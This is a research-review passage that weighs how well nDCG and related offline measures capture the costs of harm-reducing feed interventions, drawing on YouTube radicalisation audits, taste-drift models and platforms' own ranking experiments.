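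Under the examination hypothesis, a post's position affects users' responses only by affecting whether they see it. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *The Ranking Effect*. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts and asked them to pick one to three posts out of ten to read. The researchers rotated the order of the posts between screenshots. Moving a post from the top to places six to ten lowered its odds of being picked by about 40%, but didn't significantly change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was.

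DCG's standard weights fall by about two thirds over the same distance, so they would have exaggerated the effect of demotion in this experiment. On a real feed, attention may fall more steeply than it did here, because people who have to choose from ten posts presumably look at more of them than people idly scrolling. An intervention could also violate the examination hypothesis if users infer something from a post's position. For example, someone might take an opponent's post at the top of their feed as a provocation by the platform.

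Finally, the old system must have given each user some chance of seeing every post that the new system would show them. Diversity interventions are especially likely to break this assumption, which leads to the missing-data problem described earlier for news datasets. Posts that the old system rarely showed are also a problem. If a user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of viewing a post and the new system always puts it first, a single recorded like counts as a thousand. Jeunen and colleagues capped this correction at 200 in one of their tests. The cap makes the estimate steadier but too low for rarely shown posts, so it would tend to exaggerate the loss from a diversity intervention.

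Many of the reranking and rewiring tests described earlier used modelled relevance scores instead of recorded responses. Any errors in those scores carry over into nDCG and are probably largest for posts with few recorded responses, which are often the posts that an intervention brings in.

### How normalising can reverse a comparison

Even when all five assumptions hold, the proof covers DCG, not nDCG. If two users' best possible lists have DCGs of 1 and 10, the second user might just like many more posts.

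| | First user's DCG (ideal 1) | Second user's DCG (ideal 10) | Total DCG | Mean nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.75 |
| System Y | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.70 |

System Y gets more total engagement, but System X has the higher mean nDCG. If Y were the original feed and X a version with less harmful content, a researcher who looked only at mean nDCG would report that ranking quality had improved, even though total engagement had fallen by 37%.

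The reversal happens because nDCG divides each user's DCG by that user's ideal DCG before averaging. The first user's loss of 0.5 under System Y is half of their ideal, so it outweighs the second user's gain of 4, which is 40% of theirs. Dividing the total DCG for all users by the total of their ideals avoids this, giving 0.55 for X and 0.86 for Y. Jeunen and colleagues show that this version always agrees with DCG. They still advise against it because the ideal list depends on how much users would like every post, which platforms can only guess from incomplete records.

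To see how often the two measures rank recommenders differently, they trained 192 versions of two recommenders on the MovieLens film ratings. In about a quarter of all pairs of versions, one version scored higher on nDCG and the other scored higher on DCG. This would not happen if every user had the same number of relevant films in the test data, because the ideal DCG would then be the same for everyone.

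Whether this counts against nDCG depends on whose loss matters. Total DCG is the better guide to a platform's total engagement, but heavy users dominate it. Someone checking whether an intervention treats users badly may have good reason to weight each user equally. A reversal can arise only in an average over several lists. For a single list, the ideal DCG is fixed, so nDCG and DCG always agree on which of two orders is better. The problem therefore affects a floor on average nDCG, but not a floor applied to each list separately.

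### What happened at ShareChat

Jeunen and colleagues at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, compared the offline measures with a live experiment on over 40 million users of a short-video platform. The platform had a main feed and a "more like this" feed that opened when someone tapped a video. For each day, they calculated the average number of positive responses per session and the offline measures from the same day's records, then correlated the two series across days. In the table, 1 means the offline measure and real engagement rose and fell together perfectly, and −1 means they moved in exactly opposite directions. The corrected DCG and the nDCG both use measured viewing rates and adjust responses for position.

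| Feed | Response | Ranking | Standard DCG | Corrected DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Explicit, such as a like | Old | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.91 |
| Main | Explicit, such as a like | New | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.80 |
| Main | Implicit, such as finishing a video | Old | 0.57 | 0.70 | −0.80 |
| Main | Implicit, such as finishing a video | New | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.32 |
| More like this | Explicit, such as a like | Old | 0.75 | 0.79 | −0.42 |
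| More like this | Explicit, such as a like | New | 0.28 | 0.49 | −0.34 |
| More like this | Implicit, such as finishing a video | Old | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.93 |
| More like this | Implicit, such as finishing a video | New | 0.55 | 0.88 | −0.77 |

Jeunen and colleagues conclude that their corrected DCG correlates strongly with engagement. Their evidence supports this for likes on the main feed but is weak elsewhere. The reported p-values imply that each correlation uses only five or six days of data, and only three of the eight correlations for corrected DCG are statistically significant.

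nDCG can fall on days when people watch and like more, even if the ranking is no worse, which explains the negative correlations. With the standard formula, a session in which someone likes one video out of two has an nDCG of at least 0.63, because the liked video can be no lower than second. A session with ten likes spread evenly over a thousand videos has an nDCG of about 0.25, although its DCG is higher. nDCG is therefore a poor guide to how engagement changes from day to day, but a designer usually wants to know which of two rankings is better on the same day.

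Jeunen and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which the new system had clearly raised engagement on the "more like this" feed. Both DCG and nDCG were higher for the new system in all 20. DCG usually gave statistically stronger results than nDCG, except when the researchers removed the cap on the correction for rarely shown posts.

The 20 out of 20 result is weaker support than it seems, because the cases were four kinds of response on five days of one experiment, not 20 different changes. Every case was an improvement, so a measure that always favoured the new system would also have scored 20 out of 20. An intervention against harm will more often lower engagement, and the test doesn't show whether nDCG would detect such a loss or measure its size correctly.

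### When engagement is the wrong label

All of these tests use engagement as the prediction target, and that choice can determine whether an intervention lowers or raises nDCG. Suppose the top post in the earlier five-post feed is an insult that the user would reply to but would rather not see. If relevance is predicted engagement, moving the post to last place lowers nDCG from 1 to 0.954. If we instead set the post's relevance to 0 to reflect the user's wishes and keep the other scores the same, the same move raises nDCG from 0.744 to 1.

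*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) measured how far engagement on Twitter diverges from what users say they want. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

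Users judged the engagement ranking's tweets to be more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than the recent ones, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. They liked the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more overall but liked its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Engagement labels therefore seem least trustworthy for political posts, the ones that interventions against polarisation are most likely to demote.

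The type of engagement also matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their own values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. These figures are rough, because they come from 961 responses by 149 people and only 6.8% of the responses were replies. If they are right, a relevance score that counts a reply as 27 likes gives the most weight to the action least related to users' values.

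Curiosity is one reason people engage with things they don't want. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran a survey experiment in which some of the 4,120 participants saw more toxic posts than others. These participants were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference. A click on a hateful post may therefore be a worse sign of what someone wants than a click on a post that only contains swearing.

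### Ranking by what users say they want

Researchers could calculate nDCG from users' stated preferences instead, and several platforms already use survey answers in their rankings. To see what such a ranking might look like, Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that the user had rated. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile overall.

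But almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the user's opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before, and the two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side. With stated preferences as labels, nDCG would no longer fall when a designer demotes an insult that the user hates, but it would still fall when the insult is one the user enjoys because it is aimed at the other party.

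This drawback may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many ties, and Milli and colleagues broke these at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility towards opponents and did not show users more tweets from their own side.

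People may also want different things when they think about a feed as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to put together a news feed for a fictional person. The participants prioritised accuracy and diversity, and found the results more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. However, the researchers recruited only people whose engagement differed from their stated preferences, and it is easier to choose responsibly for someone else than for oneself.

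How researchers ask users what they want also affects whether users prefer the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, 29% preferred the baseline feed, and the rest had no preference. When participants specified their wishes through a structured manual process instead, the split was nearly even, at 33% to 28%.

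Ratings can also serve as labels, as they did in the RankAid tests by Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues. But people mainly rate films they chose to watch, so their ratings are weak evidence of how much they would have liked the unfamiliar films an intervention might recommend.

### nDCG as a screening test

The best argument for nDCG is that it can be computed without a live experiment, which can require millions of users and several weeks, and may give people a worse feed in the meantime. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice as a funnel, in which offline estimates eliminate most candidates and only a few reach a live test. A measure can be useful for this purpose without predicting engagement exactly. If two versions of a reranker reduce harm equally, but one keeps an nDCG of 0.98 and the other only 0.70, it makes sense to test the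 first one on users.

There is some evidence that offline screening works in online shopping. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, split visitors to the German retailer OTTO into five groups and weighted clicks and purchases differently in each group's recommendations. Their offline measure was recall, here the share of clicked products that the system had ranked in its top 20. A 1% increase in recall went with a 0.9% increase in the rate at which visitors clicked on recommendations, but a 0.2% decrease in the share of clicks that led to an order. A social media platform could face the same problem if a list that earns more replies makes fewer people return.

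Screening also requires careful comparisons. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) found that measured differences between recommenders may come as much from the test setup as from the recommenders themselves. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's engineers found many software bugs by comparing offline and online scores for the same sessions. They also found that offline accuracy looked too high when they tested on only a sample of the posts that users had ignored. A small gap in nDCG between two papers therefore means very little, though a large gap within one well-run test is more informative.

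Academic researchers usually don't run the live test that should follow offline screening. In da Silva and Jannach's survey of calibrated recommendation, 88% of the studies tested their methods offline, 8% ran user studies and only one paper reported an online experiment.

A relevance floor of 0.95 is best understood as a limit of this kind. If it applies to each list and uses the system's own scores, it guarantees that every changed list keeps at least 95% of its original DCG. In a feed of 20 equally relevant posts, for example, the designer could replace the last post with one that scores zero, but could replace the first only with one that scores at least 65% as high as the original. The floor prevents an intervention from filling the top of someone's feed with posts the system scores low.

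An nDCG floor of 0.95 doesn't limit losses of viewing time or retention to 5%. If the system overestimates the relevance of the replacement posts, the real loss of engagement could be well over 5%. If users responded to the demoted posts but didn't want them, they could be better off even though nDCG has fallen. When GAMINE halved exposure to harmful videos with a floor of 0.95, the floor kept the new recommendations close to the old ones in modelled relevance, but nobody asked viewers whether they wanted either set.

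## How do viewers' choices and changing tastes alter the results?

Viewers' choices limit what a designer can achieve by changing a feed, even when the change stays within a relevance floor. If people find extremist videos through subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, better recommendations will prevent only part of that viewing. And if watching videos changes people's tastes, recommendations that look harmless now could lead to harmful viewing later. The studies in this section measured what YouTube and other systems recommended and what people, bots or simulated users watched. None of them measured nDCG, and the only drawback they report is a change in simulated clicks.

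### Five studies of YouTube

*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender, which critics have long accused of leading viewers towards extremism step by step. But few viewers may follow the recommendations that lead to an extremist video, and those who do might have found it anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks on recommendations overstates how many views the recommendations cause.

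Researchers have studied the problem with both simulated and real viewers. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) simulated walks through YouTube's non-personalized recommendations in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave bots a viewing history first in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Two other teams tracked real people's browsing: Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, and Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) later combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by making bots copy real people's histories.

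The dates matter because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content.

| Study | Period | Data | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing | 2016 to 2019 | 309,813 Americans | No trend towards more extreme videos within a session |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | May to July 2019 | Over 2 million recommendations | A 4% chance of meeting an alt-right channel within five steps of an alt-lite one |
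| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | 1,181 Americans | 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels |
| Haroon and colleagues | After the 2019 change | 100,000 bots | Problematic channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% to 2.5% over ten steps |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Histories from 2021 and 2022 | 125 viewing histories | Following recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real people's choices |

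The 4% figure comes from YouTube's recommendations of channels. With its video recommendations, the chance was only about 0.05%. Even that is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations led to videos outside the dataset, which the simulated viewers could not follow.

### How real viewers reach extremist videos

The browsing study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is the best evidence from before the 2019 change. People who watched mainly far-right news made up about 0.05% of users. Their share fell slightly after 2016, but far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. YouTube's audience is so large that about 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video in an average month. These viewers also tended to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they already had these interests when they came to YouTube.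 But the data include only what people opened, not what YouTube had recommended.

Chen and colleagues filled that gap with a browser extension that also saved the recommendations beside each video. They looked at 290 "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The largest alternative channel was Joe Rogan's. Alternative channels accounted for 3.0% of all the videos participants watched, and extremist channels for 0.5%.

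Most of this viewing came from people who already followed such channels. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of extremist views, and the equivalent figure for alternative channels was 92.9%. About half of the views came from outside YouTube, such as from search engines or social networks.

To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions one after another:

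| Condition added | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

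Alternative and extremist channels together received 3.5% of views, so the 0.17% in the first row means about one in twenty of those views followed a recommendation that the extension recorded beside a video. This count excludes recommendations on YouTube's homepage, and the extension may have missed others.

The last two conditions may also exclude people whom YouTube did lead to extremism. Someone who discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2018 and then subscribed would count in 2020 as having sought it out. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which describes the experiments on a YouTube-like site, also notes that Chen's results don't rule out a role for recommendations in first exposure. Participants who scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more of both kinds of channel in 2020, but earlier viewing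 could also have shaped their survey answers.

The average person who subscribed to no extremist channel rarely saw recommendations to extremist videos, as Chen and colleagues say. But as a group, these non-subscribers received 55% of all such recommendations, because they far outnumber subscribers. Removing the recommendations would therefore mostly change what non-subscribers see.

The extremist figures also depend on very few people. The 0.6% who did most of the watching are about seven of the 1,181 participants.

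### What bots add

Haroon and colleagues trained each bot by having it watch 30 seconds of 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, from very left to very right. The bot then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation 20 times. About 36% of the bots received at least one recommendation for a channel on the researchers' list of problematic channels, ranging from 32% of the left and centre bots to 40% of the very right ones. The list included socialist and religious conservative channels as well as white nationalist ones. For the very right bots, the political slant of like-minded videos rose only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

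These bots show what happens to someone who accepts every suggestion. To learn whether the suggestions make matters worse, a researcher also needs to know what the same person would have watched otherwise. A later study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues made this comparison. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

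For people who watched centrist news, the choice of rule made little difference. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, all three rules led to more moderate viewing than the person's own choices. Each extra far-right video in the first 60 widened this gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on the researchers' partisan scale, so forty more would widen it by about 0.08 to 0.12, or 1 to 1.5 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing passive viewers further than they would have gone themselves, but weaker evidence that recommendations do no harm. The real people chose videos with recommendations in front of them, so their histories don't show what they would have watched without a recommender. Partisan viewers also don't pick at random. If one of 30 suggestions is extreme, a random bot will usually miss it, but a viewer who wants it can choose it.

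The results of the two bot studies are compatible, because the share of problematic recommendations can double along a trail and still be lower than the share a committed viewer would choose.

In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations became as moderate as a centrist viewer's within about 30 videos. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed some far-right videos after 90. A platform that removed far-right videos only from its sidebar would leave the ones on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied only desktop viewing, and their bots compressed months of watching into two or three days.

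### Short-video feeds

Short-video apps play one recommended video after another, so users don't have to choose from a list. Recommendations could therefore play a larger role there than on desktop YouTube, but recent audits have not settled whether they do.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 bot accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, passively watching large numbers of partisan election videos was not enough to make the bots' TikTok recommendations meaningfully partisan. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts hourly and found no evidence that TikTok was suppressing one side of three contested issues to a moderate or large degree. Neither result shows how often TikTok recommends extremist videos, or what share of the viewing of such videos its recommendations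 cause.

### Consequences for the random-walk models

The rewiring algorithms described earlier rely on simulated viewers who start anywhere and click without regard to their own views. Browsing data conflict with both assumptions.

GAMINE gives every starting point equal weight, which can distort the result. Suppose a session starting at a popular video includes two harmful videos on average, one starting at an obscure video includes ten, and a rewiring halves the second figure to five. With equal weights, average exposure falls from 6 to 3.5, or by 42%. If 95% of sessions start at the popular video, it falls from 2.4 to 2.15, or by only 10%. Equal weights can also understate the benefit, if the rewiring helps mainly at popular starting points. A platform could correct the error by weighting each video by the share of sessions that start there. Outsiders don't have those records, but they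 can use subscriber counts as a rough substitute, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did when choosing the channels where their walks started.

Real viewers of extremist videos are also more likely to stay with such content than simulated viewers who click at random. In the data from Chen and colleagues, 54.3% of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to alternative or extremist channels. Among the recommendations that viewers followed, the share was 73.8%. If these shares held at every step, a random clicker would need 2.2 steps on average to reach other content, and a real viewer would need 3.8. A simulation with random clicks would then underestimate the problem for the people who watch such videos most. It could also overestimate the benefit of replacing one link, since a viewer who wants extremist videos can pick another from the same list.

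The largest limit is that many views of extremist videos don't follow another video at all. Only 21.3% of views of extremist channels came directly from another extremist video, and 3.8% from an alternative one. Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm would therefore directly prevent only about a quarter of these views, even if it replaced every link between harmful videos and nobody found the videos some other way. The true figure is probably lower, because few views followed a recorded recommendation. GAMINE can also change links from neutral videos, which led to roughly another tenth of the views. Rewiring might prevent more views over several years if fewer people discovered and subscribed to such channels, but the browsing data can't show this.

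### When recommendations change tastes

There is some evidence that viewers' tastes change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that 23.3% of people who commented occasionally on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on alt-lite channels. The comments show that people moved, but the cause could be recommendations, creators' guest appearances on each other's shows, or events outside YouTube.

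Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, worked out what a platform should do if its recommendations change tastes and users can also find harmful content elsewhere. In their model, the platform never recommends anything harmful. At each step, the user either accepts a recommendation or picks something from everything available, including harmful items on other sites. This gives:

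chance of harm = (1 − chance of accepting) × harmful share of the user's own choices

The assumption that people look elsewhere is realistic. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research that found shutting down Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed overall, because they got it from other sources instead.

Suppose the platform tries to maximise the chance of accepting minus λ times the chance of harm. If p is the chance of accepting and h is the harmful share of the user's own choices, the goal becomes:

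p − λ(1 − p)h = p(1 + λh) − λh

If tastes are fixed, the platform can't change h, and the expression always rises with p. The best policy is therefore to maximise clicks, whatever the harm penalty λ, because every accepted recommendation gives the viewer one less chance to pick something harmful.

The result changes once tastes can move. Chee and colleagues describe both tastes and items as lists of numbers, and users prefer items whose numbers match their tastes. After each choice:

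new taste = β × original taste + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current taste

With a larger α, viewing changes tastes faster, and a larger β pulls tastes back more strongly towards where they began. Now h depends on what the platform recommends, because a user who watches harmless items that resemble harmful ones gradually comes to prefer the harmful ones too.

For example, a platform could recommend either a cage fight or a cookery video, both harmless, while other sites offer videos that glorify real violence. The table uses made-up figures and assumes that the chance of accepting stays the same.

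| | Cage fight | Cookery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user accepts | 81% | 80% |
| Harmful share of the user's own choices at first | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of harm at first | 0.95% | 1.0% |
| Harmful share of the user's own choices later | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of harm later | 5.7% | 0.4% |

A platform that maximises clicks picks the cage fight. A platform that subtracts a penalty for harm but treats tastes as fixed also picks it, because it looks slightly safer at first. In the long run, the cage fight leads to about 14 times as much harm as the cookery video. If the relevance score is the chance that the viewer accepts a video, a one-item list with the cookery video has an nDCG of 0.80 / 0.81, or 0.988. An nDCG floor of 0.95 would therefore allow the cookery video, the better choice, but neither the floor nor the harm scores would lead the platform to pick it.

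Chee and colleagues prove that a fixed harm penalty, which ignores changing tastes, can leave the recommendations exactly as they were. Harm may then rise, but by no more than it would without the penalty. Their proof doesn't cover the penalties described earlier, which demote harmful items within a feed, because their platform has none to demote.

Periodically updating the estimate of the user's tastes doesn't solve the problem. Chee and colleagues considered a platform that picks the best list for current tastes, waits for tastes to settle, and repeats. Each round still maximises clicks, and they proved that the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than under the best policy. Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the user's long-run tastes, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

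The test used simulated users based on MovieLens ratings. A film counted as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" for violence, sex, profanity, drug use or frightening scenes. The baseline in the table is the policy that would be best if tastes never changed.

| Genre | Chance of harm, fixed-taste policy | Chance of harm, new method | Clicks, fixed-taste policy | Clicks, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
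| Action | 7.1% | 5.5% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Adventure | 4.8% | 4.1% | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Comedy | 6.2% | 4.5% | 64.5% | 71.7% |
| Fantasy | 4.0% | 3.4% | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Science fiction | 5.4% | 3.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

The new method reduced harm by 15% to 31% and also increased clicks. It can do both because it leads users towards tastes that the platform can satisfy. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is larger because the baseline is random recommendations, and that figure is for a combined score of clicks and harm.

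These gains depend on how fast tastes change, and Chee and colleagues chose those rates themselves. When they increased β, which keeps users closer to their original tastes, the method's advantage shrank. The browsing data showed no drift within YouTube sessions, which suggests that recommendations change most people's tastes slowly, if at all. Because the method deliberately steers people's tastes, it also raises the question of whether a platform should do so.

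### When other people's reactions change the ranking

Recommendations can become more extreme even if nobody's tastes change. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied rankings in which each user's reactions affect what the next user sees. If people with strong views like and share more, and the system counts likes and shares heavily, their favourite articles rise in the ranking. More moderate users on the same side then click on those articles because they are at the top.

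In a first experiment, 432 Americans each chose from lists of ten news articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. The articles in each list covered the same event and appeared in random order. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it. People preferred articles from their own side. After clicking, about half of those with the strongest views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

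In the second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as they clicked. One version showed everybody the same ranking and counted only clicks. The other kept separate rankings for left, centre and right, and gave an article 100 extra points for a like or share and one for a click. Each version ran three times per topic, with about 250 people in each run.

| Average place in the list of ten | Shared ranking, clicks only | Left's own ranking | Right's own ranking |
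|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left articles | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Centrist articles | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Extreme right articles | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

In the personalised version, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Centrist users' clicks didn't change significantly.

"Extreme" is a strong word for these articles, because D'Ignazi and colleagues relied on the website Ground News's ratings of news outlets and counted outlets rated simply "left" or "right" as extreme, along with those rated "far left" and "far right". The experiment therefore shows that partisan news can displace centrist news, but it didn't test extremist content. It also changed personalisation and the reward for likes at the same time, so only the accompanying simulations separate their effects. In the simulations, both made clicks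 more extreme, and personalisation had the stronger effect on the gap between left and right. Clicks within one run influence each other, and three runs per topic are too few to test for differences between whole runs.

This feedback matters for harm reduction because platforms compute relevance scores from the same kind of reactions. If enthusiastic partisans have already pushed an article up the ranking, users' later clicks on it will raise its predicted relevance, and demoting it will appear to lower nDCG more than it would have under a neutral ranking.

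*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which opinions could change too. In it, 100 agents run by language models wrote posts to each other about remote work. Adding recommended contacts or posts raised polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, from 0.64 to between 0.69 and 0.76. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of views, the range was only 0.68 to 0.72, so part of the effect came from agents reading more.

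Such a simulation can show that recommendations would drive opinions apart if people reacted as these agents do. But the agents had their own tendency to become more extreme. After reading a post from the other side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Even after reading a more moderate post from their own side, they became more extreme about a fifth of the time.

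## What have platforms' own experiments shown about the cost?

A platform can measure losses that nDCG leaves out by changing the feed for some users and seeing whether they spend less time on it or stop coming back. Companies publish few of these results. Cunningham and colleagues collected what was public by 2024 for their workshop report, drawing on company statements, published studies and, for much of it, leaked Facebook documents. The table combines their figures with others from news reports and research papers. All the figures are changes in how much people used the platform, not losses of nDCG. An impression is one showing of a post to one user, and a session is one visit.

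| Change | Effect on use | Measured after | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5%, later higher than without the change | Three weeks; three months | Company executive, quoted in a book |
| Facebook switches off some quality signals | Impressions up about 0.4%, later less activity (size not public) | One month; two years | Leaked document; journalist's book |
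| Facebook shows a nearly chronological feed, 2018 | Time down 3% and still falling | Ten days | Leaked document |
| Facebook and Instagram show a chronological feed, 2020 | Time down 20% and 10% | Three months | Published study, run with Meta |
| Twitter shows a chronological feed | About 38% fewer impressions a day | Several years | Published paper |
| Facebook hides reshared posts, 2020 | Time down about 5% | Three months | Published study, run with Meta |
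| Facebook strongly demotes posts "bad for the world" | Fewer sessions (size not public) | Not public | Leak to a newspaper |
| Facebook demotes more such posts, but less strongly | No fall in sessions or time | Not public | Leak to a newspaper |
| Facebook ignores predicted comments and shares on political posts | Less use (size not public) | Not public | Leak to a newspaper |
| Meta ranks videos partly by predicted survey answers | Sessions up 0.03% | 14 days | Published study by Meta staff |

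### Losses that reversed

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group with the old ranking. The figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a margin of error or the size of the final gain.

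Facebook ran a similar experiment in reverse, removing some of the quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. These signals are scores that don't depend on who is looking at an item, such as a rating of how spammy it is. A month later, the group was more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, it was less active than other users. The first result is in a leaked document from 2019, and the second is in a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

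Facebook still penalised clickbait in everyone else's feed, so publishers had little reason to produce more of it for this group. If Facebook had removed the signals for everybody, publishers would probably have produced more clickbait, and the eventual loss might have been larger.

### How a two-week test can mislead

People may click on many misleading headlines before they tire of the app, so clicks rise at once and departures come later. Suppose a platform demotes clickbait, and each user immediately views 0.4% fewer posts a day, but the share of users who leave for good falls from 1% a month to 0.95%. After two weeks, total daily views are still down by nearly 0.4%. The retained users offset this loss after about eight months, and after two years total daily views are about 0.8% higher than they would otherwise have been.

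The early sign of that gain is a difference in departures. To have an 80% chance of detecting it within two weeks, the platform would need about 1.2 million users in each group. The fall in views would be obvious much sooner, so a team that rejects any change with a significant loss after two weeks would reject this one.

Staff may have good reason to follow such a rule. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams often have targets for short-run engagement, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement. A company can therefore know from its holdouts that higher quality benefits it in the long run and still reject most changes that would improve quality.

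Short tests can also understate how much a change reduces time spent. Facebook's nearly chronological feed of 2018 had lowered time spent by only 3% when the company stopped the test after ten days, but the loss was still growing. The 2020 study found an average fall of 20% over three months. The two experiments involved different users in different years, so test length doesn't explain the whole gap, but ten days would have been a poor guide to the effect over three months.

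Another weakness of testing a change on a small share of users is that publishers have no reason to adapt to it. In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a points total in which a like counted for 1, a reshare without text for 5 and a significant comment for 30. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents in which one Polish party's social media team was reported to have estimated that its posts went from half negative to 80% negative because of the change.

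The results of the MSI change also depended on what was measured. According to the same documents, time on Facebook fell, but the number of daily users mostly improved in tests from August 2018. Cunningham and colleagues note that 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction than in a holdout group. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

### What chronological feeds can show

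A newest-first feed is a blunt alternative to engagement ranking because it ignores a post's quality as well as the user's likelihood of clicking on it. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to such a feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Untrustworthy content's share of views rose by 70% on Facebook, as mentioned earlier, and by 20% on Instagram. Exposure to uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half. Polarisation did not change measurably on either platform.

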